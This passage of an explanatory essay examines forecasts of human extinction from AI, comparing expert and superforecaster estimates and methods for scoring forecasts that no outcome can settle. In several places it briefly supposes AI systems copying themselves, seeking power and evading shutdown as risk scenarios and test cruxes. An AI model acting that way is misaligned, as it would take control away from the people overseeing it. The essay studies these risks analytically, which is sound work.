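| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. For 2100 it was only about eight times as high, although the gap grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points.

Members of the same group also disagreed widely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

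Neither group was a random sample. Readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite figures showing that 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out. But selection may have worked in both directions. In the podcast interview *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't real, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join.

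The Metaculus crowd's forecasts fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. In 2023 the crowd gave a 3.99% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 1.9% chance of extinction. Together, these figures imply that nearly half of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The two Metaculus figures don't contradict each other, but they come from separate questions, so perhaps no individual forecaster believes both. The catastrophe question also refers to an AI "failure-mode", which may exclude deliberate killing with AI.

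Metaculus' questions about the arrival of advanced AI are just as hard to combine. In 2024 the crowd gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which requires only good results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In June 2026 its forecast for the first general AI system still gave only about a 70% chance by 2039. Multiplying the chance that advanced AI arrives by the chance that it then causes a disaster is valid only if both forecasts are about the same kind of AI.

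### How little the debate changed

Before the debate, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end of the tournament, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times, and the superforecasters had moved further from the experts' original view. Karger puts little weight on even this convergence, because news during those months could also explain it.

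Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, since no result would embarrass them for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

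The failure to agree doesn't by itself show bias, because forecasters who reason correctly from the same few facts can still reach very different answers, as in the earlier example with two past cases. The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is better evidence of bias, but it can also be explained without it. Karger notes that a flat line and an exponential curve look much the same at the beginning. Someone who expects explosive AI progress in the 2040s can therefore make ordinary forecasts for 2024.

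The discussion format may not have helped. One participant, commenting on the announcement, doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated topics, and another recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. The institute also ran a smaller follow-up with 22 people, some concerned about AI and others sceptical of the risk. Karger estimated that they spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The two groups came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

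The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the long-run risk. They expected the best one to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. One crux was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. By the rule against predictable updates, if it didn't happen, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%.

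The two groups' views were closer than their headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. Such outcomes included the loss of half the population as well as extinction. The groups therefore disagreed largely about how soon such harm would come. This is consistent with the tournament, where the ratio between the two groups' forecasts shrank at longer horizons.

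### What short-run accuracy says about long-run estimates

Once 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. If accurate forecasters had consistently given higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, readers would have some reason to prefer those estimates.

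This result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to judging long-run risk. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be significant, and a score on 38 questions measures skill imprecisely. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and the test would miss it about half the time. Since most participants were superforecasters or specialists, they may also have been too similar in skill for the scores to separate them.

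We can't tell from the scores so far whether the high or low estimates are more credible, so neither camp can claim that its track record supports its view of extinction. The result doesn't show that the estimates are equally credible.

The experts gave more probability than the superforecasters to the AI test results that occurred, and they also saw more danger. But those results concerned how quickly AI would improve, which is only one part of the risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that general AI would arrive by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures cover only the people who answered this later survey.) Fast progress therefore gives superforecasters a reason to raise their estimate, but by their own reckoning only about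 fourfold. Even if both groups became certain that general AI was coming, the experts' estimate would still be six times as high.

### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide governments, though they don't object to such forecasts as research. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification that reasonable people can accept. A forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible explanations and reject each of them for AI.

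Forecasters can estimate probabilities from similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar. Political events are harder to forecast this way, but even Greece leaving the euro could have been compared with other countries withdrawing from international agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in estimating whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

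A forecaster can instead derive the figure from a theory. This works for asteroids, even though nobody has seen a civilisation-ending impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact could ruin agriculture worldwide. The extrapolation is reasonable because large and small asteroids follow the same physics. Nobody knows whether small AI accidents and a global loss of control would have the same causes, so we can't work out the frequency of a global loss of control by counting small accidents.

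People have tried to build AI estimates from parts. Hadshar cites one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for harm by 2070, which multiplies four judgements:

- 65% that people will be able to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, at a reasonable cost
- 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so
- 40% that systems which don't seek power will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones which do
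- 65% that some of these systems will then seek power and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars

The product is about 14%. A reader can see which step to dispute, which is an advantage over a bare 14%. But the probability of each step is still a personal judgement. Someone who halved all four would get 0.8%, and there is no theory for deciding which set of figures is right.

The remaining reason to trust a forecast of AI catastrophe is the forecaster's track record. We trust some people's political forecasts without an explanation because they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if someone good at predicting elections predicted that aliens would arrive next year, we would have no reason to believe it. They also argue that it is hard to tell from forecasters' accuracy scores whether they exaggerate rare risks.

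### How many rare events a test needs

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each event in a series of independent questions, and another gives 5%. Each time an event fails to happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome 99% and the second had given it 95%. The evidence therefore shifts towards the first by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If none of the events happens, the number of questions needed to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1 is

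$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.99/0.95)} \approx 72.6$$

or 73 in practice. On each question, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.0001 and the second's is 0.0025, a difference of only 0.0024. Even if 1% is the correct probability, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the 73 events happens. One such event would cut the odds to about 4 to 1, and it would take about 40 more questions without an event to restore them.

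Smaller probabilities need longer tests:

| Forecasts to compare | Questions without an event for 20-to-1 odds | Brier difference per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 73 | 0.0024 |
| 0.38% and 3% (the tournament's medians for AI extinction) | 113 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 332 | 0.0001 |
| One in a million and 0.1% | 2,998 | 0.000001 |

The test cannot work for AI extinction, because no one can ask 113 independent questions about it and nobody would survive to record a Yes. Questions about smaller AI disasters would be more practical, but their outcomes would be correlated, so a platform would need more than 113.

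Narayanan and Kapoor give a much larger number. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who does too but never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score.

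These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events drowns out the small difference on rare ones. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was above 1%. With a floor of *ε* = 0.01, the average difference in log score per question is *ε*²/4 and its standard deviation is about *ε*/2, so the number needed is roughly

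$$N \approx \left(1.645 \times \frac{\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon^2/4}\right)^2 \approx \frac{10.8}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 108{,}000$$

Detecting exaggerated rare risks with the Brier score takes about 80,000 questions. Only about one in a hundred of those would have a true probability below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such questions would need around a thousand. That is difficult but possible for events such as deaths from rare accidents. Exaggerated rare risks are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, as long as there are many rare events of the same kind to ask about, which is not the case for AI extinction.

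They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad log score. But a high estimate isn't necessarily inflated. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The right probability to report is the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. When forecasters are very unsure how small a risk is, the higher possibilities account for most of their estimate.

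### Percentages and odds

People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the organiser asks for them. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both medians fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The institute then asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them the known probabilities of about ten events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller than before, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

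This experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. A later version without the least likely examples suggests that the examples had some effect. Several people chose the lowest number on the list, whatever it was. They may have meant only that extinction caused by AI was very unlikely, and used the list to find a number that sounded right.

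People who are optimistic about AI can still give a high probability of catastrophe. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

Comparison events may still improve forecasts where the truth is known. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. She first said less than one in a million, but after he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 or so that he remembered. This is only one good guess, though, and Rodriguez could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does. No event with a known frequency is similar enough to AI extinction to support the same kind of reasoning.

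When Karger described these results in 2024, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect in these groups, because experts have settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If a change of format reduced the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of only 100, the result would be about 1 in 26,000.

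### Forecasts made decades ahead

The tournament's questions about 2100 also required predictions much further ahead than forecasters usually make. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence of superforecasters' accuracy over such long periods.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of long-range forecasting. They scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did no better than generalists on borders but beat them on nuclear weapons, so long-range forecasting isn't always hopeless.

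Those questions were easier than AI questions because few countries acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders in any decade, so "no change" was a good starting forecast for almost every country. Forecasters could also compare many countries and look for early signs, such as a nuclear programme. AI abilities change every few months, so "no change" has been a poor forecast of them. "No extinction" has always been right so far, but it would have the same record just before an extinction.

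The closest AI equivalent of a nuclear programme might be a test showing that a system can evade shutdown. Experts on nuclear weapons could look at countries that had started programmes and either finished or abandoned them, but no one has seen what follows when an AI system gains the ability to evade all human control.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median expert 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will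 favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The question is about the arrival of general AI, so neither result would show how dangerous it is.

### Whether to state a number anyway

Defenders of these estimates reply that policymakers can't avoid judging probabilities, because choosing either to restrict AI or to leave it alone implies a judgment about whether the risk is large enough to justify restrictions. Karger argues that debates about AI already rest on unstated assumptions about the size of the risk, and that publishing numbers lets people see where they disagree. Words like "unlikely" and "negligible" can hide these disagreements, since one person may use them for 10% and another for one in a million.

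Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. They also say that Khan's 15% was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, so they evidently have some idea of a reasonable figure. As one reader of their essay objected, a risk too uncertain to justify restrictions is also too uncertain to show that they are unnecessary.

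This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that governments can do without probabilities, but it doesn't make the published numbers accurate. People can scrutinize a stated probability only if they can examine the estimates behind it, such as when general AI will arrive or whether a safety test will fail. If someone says 3% and can't explain why it isn't 0.03%, we learn little from the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments shouldn't treat the median of such answers as a measurement.

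Karger suggests checking whether a decision would change if a different group's estimate were correct. Suppose a safety programme would reduce the risk of AI extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save about 3 million lives on average if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% were correct, and 24 million if the experts' 3% were. Many programmes would be worth their cost in either case. But if the risk is 1 in 30 million, as the public said when asked for odds, the programme would save about 27 lives on average. This decision therefore depends much less on whether the experts or the superforecasters are right than on whether any of these people can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

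The tournament's participants agreed more on priorities than on probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They may have thought that work on AI risk was underfunded, which they could judge without knowing exactly how large the risk is.

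A government can't choose a policy from a probability of extinction alone, even an accurate one. Another reader of the essay compared AI to an asteroid that people are certain they can deflect. The chance that it destroys humanity is close to zero, but only because people will deflect it, so the low probability is no reason to cancel the mission. Estimates of AI risk likewise depend on the precautions each forecaster expects people to take. A government needs one estimate with the policy and one without it, and the tournament's main questions covered neither.

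## Ways to reward careful estimates when no outcome will settle them

A government can ask forecasters how risky AI would be with and without some policy. But at most one of the two situations will occur, and the outcome may be known too late to score anyone. Organisers can instead pay forecasters based on what other people say, or ask about something that will have an answer sooner.

### What happens to effort without a score

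Under the Brier score, an honest report has the best expected score. If the organiser scores the question only with probability *r*, every report's expected score is multiplied by *r*. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that the honest report is still best for any *r* above zero. When *r* is zero, all reports have the same expected score.

Forecasters have less reason to put in effort long before *r* reaches zero. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score). A forecaster who would otherwise say 50% can spend a day finding out whether the right figure is 30% or 70%. This lowers her expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, which raises her expected payment by $40. If there is only a 5% chance that anyone will score the question, the increase is $2. She still has no reason to lie, but she will probably skip the research and report 50%.

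Questions about catastrophe also undermine the incentive to report honestly. Someone who expects no payment after a catastrophe cares about her score only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If she believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected penalty is (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0 whatever she believes. Lehmann compares this to asking people how likely a firm is to go bankrupt before it pays them.

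People also work for pride, curiosity and reputation, so unscored forecasts still have some value. The practical question is how much a substitute reward can improve their accuracy.

### Predicting another group's median

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters with strong records to predict each other's forecasts. The organiser splits them into two groups that can't communicate and asks both the same question. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. If that median is 4%, someone who said 5% gets a penalty of 0.0001 and someone who said 20% gets one of 0.0256. The organiser hopes that forecasters will expect the other group to get close to the truth, and so will try to do the same.

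Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another might settle on an answer that takes less effort. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If the other two say 0, anyone who gives the modelled answer loses the prize. But if everyone knows that Anna always does the modelling, the others can match her only by doing it too.

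That argument depends on a prize that requires everyone to match. For real use, Karger and colleagues recommend a version whose target is a median, which one diligent person in a team of twelve doesn't change. If everyone else on both teams says 0, saying 0 still pays best.

A forecaster who has found something unusual, such as an untranslated article, also has a reason to ignore it if the other group won't know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each member has a 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 will miss it 0.5% of the time, compared with 28% for a team of 12.

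They tested the method on ten questions that would have answers within a month, about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third was entered in a lottery for the same prizes. The table gives each group's median error (lower is better), in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean.

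| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error over five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both clearly beat the lottery. Across the full set of percentiles, reciprocal scoring produced about two-thirds as much improvement as ordinary scoring, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.03).

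Lehmann objects that the participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom the researchers scored against real outcomes, rather than those of equals who were predicting the participants' answers in turn. They may well have treated the superforecasters' answers as a stand-in for the truth. The experiment therefore shows that people work harder to match a panel they respect, but not that two groups with only each other to match will do the same, which is the situation on a question about AI in 2100. Participants might also skip the research on such a question and repeat a median that superforecasters have already published.

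Other experiments suggest that people try harder when they are paid to match others' answers. In one that Lehmann describes, people had to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one. Before guessing, they could do a tedious unpaid task to draw a marble from the true box. Those who bet on other participants' answers did the task more often than those with no incentive, but less often than those who bet on which box was the true one.

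A market can work in a similar way. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people forecast one after another, and after each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

$$r\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}$$

where *qₜ* is their own forecast, *qₜ₋₁* the one before it and *r* the final one. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if it ends at 80% and loses 0.09 if it ends at 50%. If everyone just repeats the first number, nobody earns anything, which removes the lazy solution that Anna, Bob and Charlie had.

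Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior and that, given the true answer, one person's evidence is unrelated to another's. Forecasters who start from different views of technology and have all read the same report on AI meet neither condition.

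### Answers that are more common than people predicted

Paying people to match the majority penalises anyone who knows something most others don't. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, describes a method that avoids this. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out more common than the respondents collectively predicted.

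The same idea also gives a way to pick an answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expected almost everyone to agree. The minority who said no, many of whom probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted, so the method correctly picked it as the *surprisingly popular* answer.

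To see why this can work, suppose that 60% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% if it were. People know both figures but not which applies, and at first think the two equally likely. Someone inclined to say yes treats that as evidence for the 90% figure, raises its probability from 50% to 60%, and predicts 78% yes votes. Someone inclined to say no lowers it to 20% and predicts 66%. The average prediction is 73%, but only 60% vote yes, because Philadelphia is not the capital.

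Prelec's truth serum turns the surprise into a payment. The score for an answer is

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{share that people predicted}}$$

where the predicted share is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. In this example, "no" earns ln(0.40/0.26) = 0.42 and "yes" earns ln(0.60/0.73) = −0.20. Before the votes are in, a person inclined to say no expects to gain 0.17 by saying so and to lose 0.12 by saying yes. A person inclined to say yes expects to gain 0.02 by saying so and to lose 0.33 by saying no. Both do best by being honest.

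Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items with known answers, covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

The art results are the most relevant to forecasting. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted that shared knowledge once per voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% of people voted for it. A crowd whose members all assume that new technology arrives slowly might need the same correction.

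However, forecasting is harder than the tasks in these studies, where some people already knew the capital or could recognise an expensive painting. Lehmann reports that when Lee and colleagues tried the approach on American football games, even respondents who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

Evidence for the truth serum as a payment scheme is also thin, because researchers seldom explain the formula to participants. Most just tell them that honest answers earn the most, which does make people more honest. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, and 47% after being told this. People who really had to pay gave 44%. But the same assurance might have worked with a different formula or no formula at all.

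People who understand such a scheme may exploit it. A related method, *peer prediction*, pays people for reports that fit with another person's. In a repeated game that used it, players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while players who received a flat fee were more honest. The players had many rounds to practise and honest reporting took no effort, so the method might work better for a single difficult forecast.

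The methods have a more basic problem when there is little data. The Philadelphia calculation assumes that people share the same prior, so that any surprise reflects evidence. Suppose 60% of a panel says that general AI will arrive before 2040, but enthusiasts are so prominent online that everyone had predicted 70%. "No" is then surprisingly popular only because the panel misjudged its own membership. Prelec and colleagues say that the rule finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, and that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

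### Questions that a panel will settle

An organiser can also define the outcome as what a panel will say later. LEAP's question on general AI works this way. Forecasters estimate the chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen. This avoids the need to run specific tests, such as having an AI assemble a model car or play a 1980s video game, and the panel can consider abilities that the question writers didn't foresee.

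A forecast on a question judged by a panel is a forecast of the panel's opinion. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will meet the definition by 2050. She thinks the panel has an 80% chance of agreeing if AI does meet it, and a 10% chance of wrongly saying so if AI doesn't. Her forecast should be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%. Readers who want her opinion about AI need the 60%, and they can't work it out from the 52% without knowing how accurate she thinks the panel is.

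The wording still matters, because panellists have to know what they are voting on. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes the same AGI in two ways. The main text uses the criteria given earlier, which compare the system with the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A system could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

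Readers can also mistake a forecast vote share for a probability. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030, and the average expert expected 23% to choose the fastest. One forecaster might answer 23% because she is sure that 23% will choose it. Another might answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first is certain that the fastest description won't win a majority, while the second thinks it has a 23% chance of winning one.

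Organisers could test panels on questions with known answers, withholding the answers until the panellists had voted. LEAP's AGI vote can't provide that check, because the vote itself settles the question.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods can give the highest score to an error that everyone shares. Under reciprocal scoring, if the truth is *θ* and the other group's median is too high by *b*, the forecast that scores best is *θ* + *b*, even for someone who knows *θ*. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on forecasters whose records are so good that nobody expects them to be biased. In 2022, superforecasters had excellent records on geopolitics but still greatly underestimated AI test scores. A participant who expected this would have scored better by underestimating them too.

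Karger and colleagues had a similar result when they used reciprocal scoring on COVID-19. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of the disease with and without each of 13 policies. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Parts of the ranking fit later research, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Other parts fit less well, such as ranking a three-week stay-at-home order first among single policies.

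The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast across both teams was 280,000 for 2020, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecast of 317,000 for all of 2021 would have been much closer to the truth than 110,000, but would presumably have earned less.

Deliberate gaming probably wasn't the main cause. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The forecasters had drawn on published models and news stories available to both teams. Ordinary scoring might not have prevented the error either, but it would have shown afterwards who had been least wrong, which nobody will be able to find out for the policies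 or for extinction.

### Indicators that resolve sooner

Ordinary scoring works again if the organiser asks about an *indicator*, an event that will or won't happen within a few years and that bears on the long-run question. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of general AI by 2035 at 30%. The indicator is whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system can reliably complete software projects that take a skilled person a month. She thinks this has a 70% chance if general AI is coming by 2035 and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the indicator occurs, her estimate becomes

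$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.21}{0.35} = 60\%$$

If it doesn't, her estimate drops to 0.09/0.65, or about 14%. She gives the indicator a 35% chance of occurring, so her expected estimate is 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 14%, or 30%, the same as her current one. Her uncertainty, measured by *p*(1 − *p*), starts at 0.21 and falls by 23% on average once she knows whether the indicator occurred, which makes it a very good indicator.

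Estimates of rare catastrophes are much harder to move. Suppose a test in 2030 could show that an AI system can evade shutdown, and forecasters think the chance of that result is 60% if AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and 20% if it won't. The tournament's median expert, who put the risk of extinction at 3%, would rise to 8.5% after such a result and fall to 1.5% without it. The median superforecaster, who put it at 0.38%, would rise to 1.1% or fall to 0.19%. On average, learning the test's outcome would remove less than 3% of the expert's uncertainty.

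A positive result also wouldn't settle their dispute. It would multiply both forecasters' odds by three, so the expert's estimate would still be more than seven times the superforecaster's, and the gap in percentage points would grow. Their odds would get closer only if they disagreed about how likely the indicator is in each case. In the tournament's 22-person follow-up, participants expected the best such question they found to close only about 4% of the gap between the two sides.

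Finding good indicators may be a skill in its own right. Karger and colleagues suggested in 2022 that tournaments could also measure how well people predict which questions other forecasters will judge informative. But an indicator chosen this way could be popular without being useful.

Language models don't yet seem to be much help in predicting which factual questions forecasts will disagree on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to list these questions in advance for their own forecasts. They then generated many forecasts for 15 Metaculus events and 59 basketball games, and compared them in pairs to find where they actually disagreed. The models' lists matched these disagreements less often than randomly shuffled lists did. The model making the list hadn't seen the web searches behind the Metaculus forecasts, but for the basketball games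 it had read the same reports that the forecasts used. The paper also cites a benchmark that scores a model's chosen question by how far the answer to that question moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random.

Another proposal, *choice-matching*, uses an indicator to pay people for an honest long-run answer. In Lehmann's illustration, people estimate how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's payment depends partly on their own accuracy on the milestone and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A sceptic expects other sceptics to be right about the milestone, so she expects to earn the most by giving her honest answer about 2100, which groups her with them.

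This method works only if people with different long-run views also make different short-run forecasts. In a trial in Warsaw, researchers paired willingness to pay for solar panels with donations to reforestation, but only 54% of people thought the two were related. For AI risk, the people most worried about 2100 made fairly ordinary forecasts for the next few years, so it would hardly matter which group they joined.

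### Conditional questions

A *conditional question* asks for the chance of *B* if *A* happens. The organiser scores it only if *A* happens and otherwise cancels it. If *A* has a 5% chance, a day of research that would be worth $40 if the question were certain to be scored is worth $2 on average.

Even a perfect answer doesn't measure the effect of *A*. Karger and colleagues give the example of a law requiring masks. A forecaster convinced that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the law passes, because governments are most likely to pass it when an epidemic is severe.

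The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. A licensing law would halve the chance of a disaster either way, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it is fairly safe. But legislators have an 80% chance of passing the law if AI is dangerous, since there will be alarming incidents, and only a 10% chance if it is fairly safe.

| | With the law | Without the law |
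|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster, given what legislators do | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Chance of disaster, if someone imposed the choice today | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Accurate forecasts of the risk would be 6.8% if the law passes and 2.0% if it doesn't, and a careless reader would conclude that the law more than triples the risk. The forecasts differ because the law's passage is evidence that AI is dangerous.

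For this reason, Karger and colleagues asked their COVID-19 teams to imagine that the government introduced each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The teams were then estimating each policy's causal effect, which no outcome can settle, so the researchers had to use reciprocal scoring.

Another approach Alexander describes is to add the confusing factors to the condition. In the example above, forecasters would estimate the risk with and without the law, first assuming that AI is dangerous and then that it is safe. Both comparisons would correctly show that the law halves the risk. Ten yes/no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI forecaster. Someone still has to think of the right factors. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models in about 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than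 on ordinary ones.

The institute now plans to test causal forecasts on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Causal questions would then have known answers, which they lack in real life. However, forecasters can study thousands of finished Freeciv games, while they have no past example of a society that built general AI.
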